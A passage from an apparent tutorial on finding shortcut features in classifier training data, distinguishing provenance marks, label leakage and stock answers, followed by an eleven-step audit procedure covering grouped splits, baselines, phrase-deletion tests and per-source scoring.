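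Balancing is therefore the better default for provenance marks, and stock answers should stay. But balancing doesn't work for label leakage. A secrecy marking, for example, predicts the label within every embassy's cables, so weighting by source won't weaken it, and the only remedy is to remove it before training. Deletion is also the fallback for a phrase like "Depot return" until workshop C repairs some displays.

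### An audit of one dataset, step by step

The order matters, because duplicates distort the counts and a test set is spoiled once someone has used it to choose a repair.

1. Write down the decision the classifier will support and when someone has to make it. Remove every field and sentence that won't exist by then.
2. Tabulate the label against each known fact about provenance, such as site, author, template and month. Mark the empty cells, since weighting can't repair them.
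3. Group near-duplicates, and records of the same case or patient. Count each group once when testing phrases.
4. Set aside a final test set made of whole groups. If there are enough sources, include one source that appears nowhere else.
5. List recurring phrases in the remaining records, including short ones and those in only 1% or 2% of records. Check also for records that lack a phrase nearly all the others have. Compare each phrase with the label across the collection and then within each source.
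6. Sort the phrases that predict the label. If the link disappears within sources, treat the phrase as a provenance mark. If it persists, find out when the author wrote the phrase, which separates leakage from a stock answer. Where a source has only one label, ask someone who knows how the records came about.
7. Run the cheap baselines: the most common class, the source alone, the length alone and the suspect phrases alone.
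8. Train the full classifier and compare a random split with a grouped one, then leave out each source in turn. Report ROC-AUC as well as accuracy, so that a change in the mix of classes doesn't pass for a failure to generalise.
9. Delete each suspect phrase from the development records without leaving a placeholder, and delete equally many other words as a control. Add the phrase to records from sources that don't use it. A change in the predictions shows dependence, but if nothing changes, repeat the test with several marks of the same source removed together.
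10. Remove leakage, balance the sources across labels, and keep the stock answers. Retrain and repeat steps 7 to 9, because the classifier may have moved on to another mark.
11. Score the chosen classifier once on the final test set, separately for every combination of source and label. For the workshops, that table would have shown 0% on workshop A's displays behind an overall accuracy of 82.4%.
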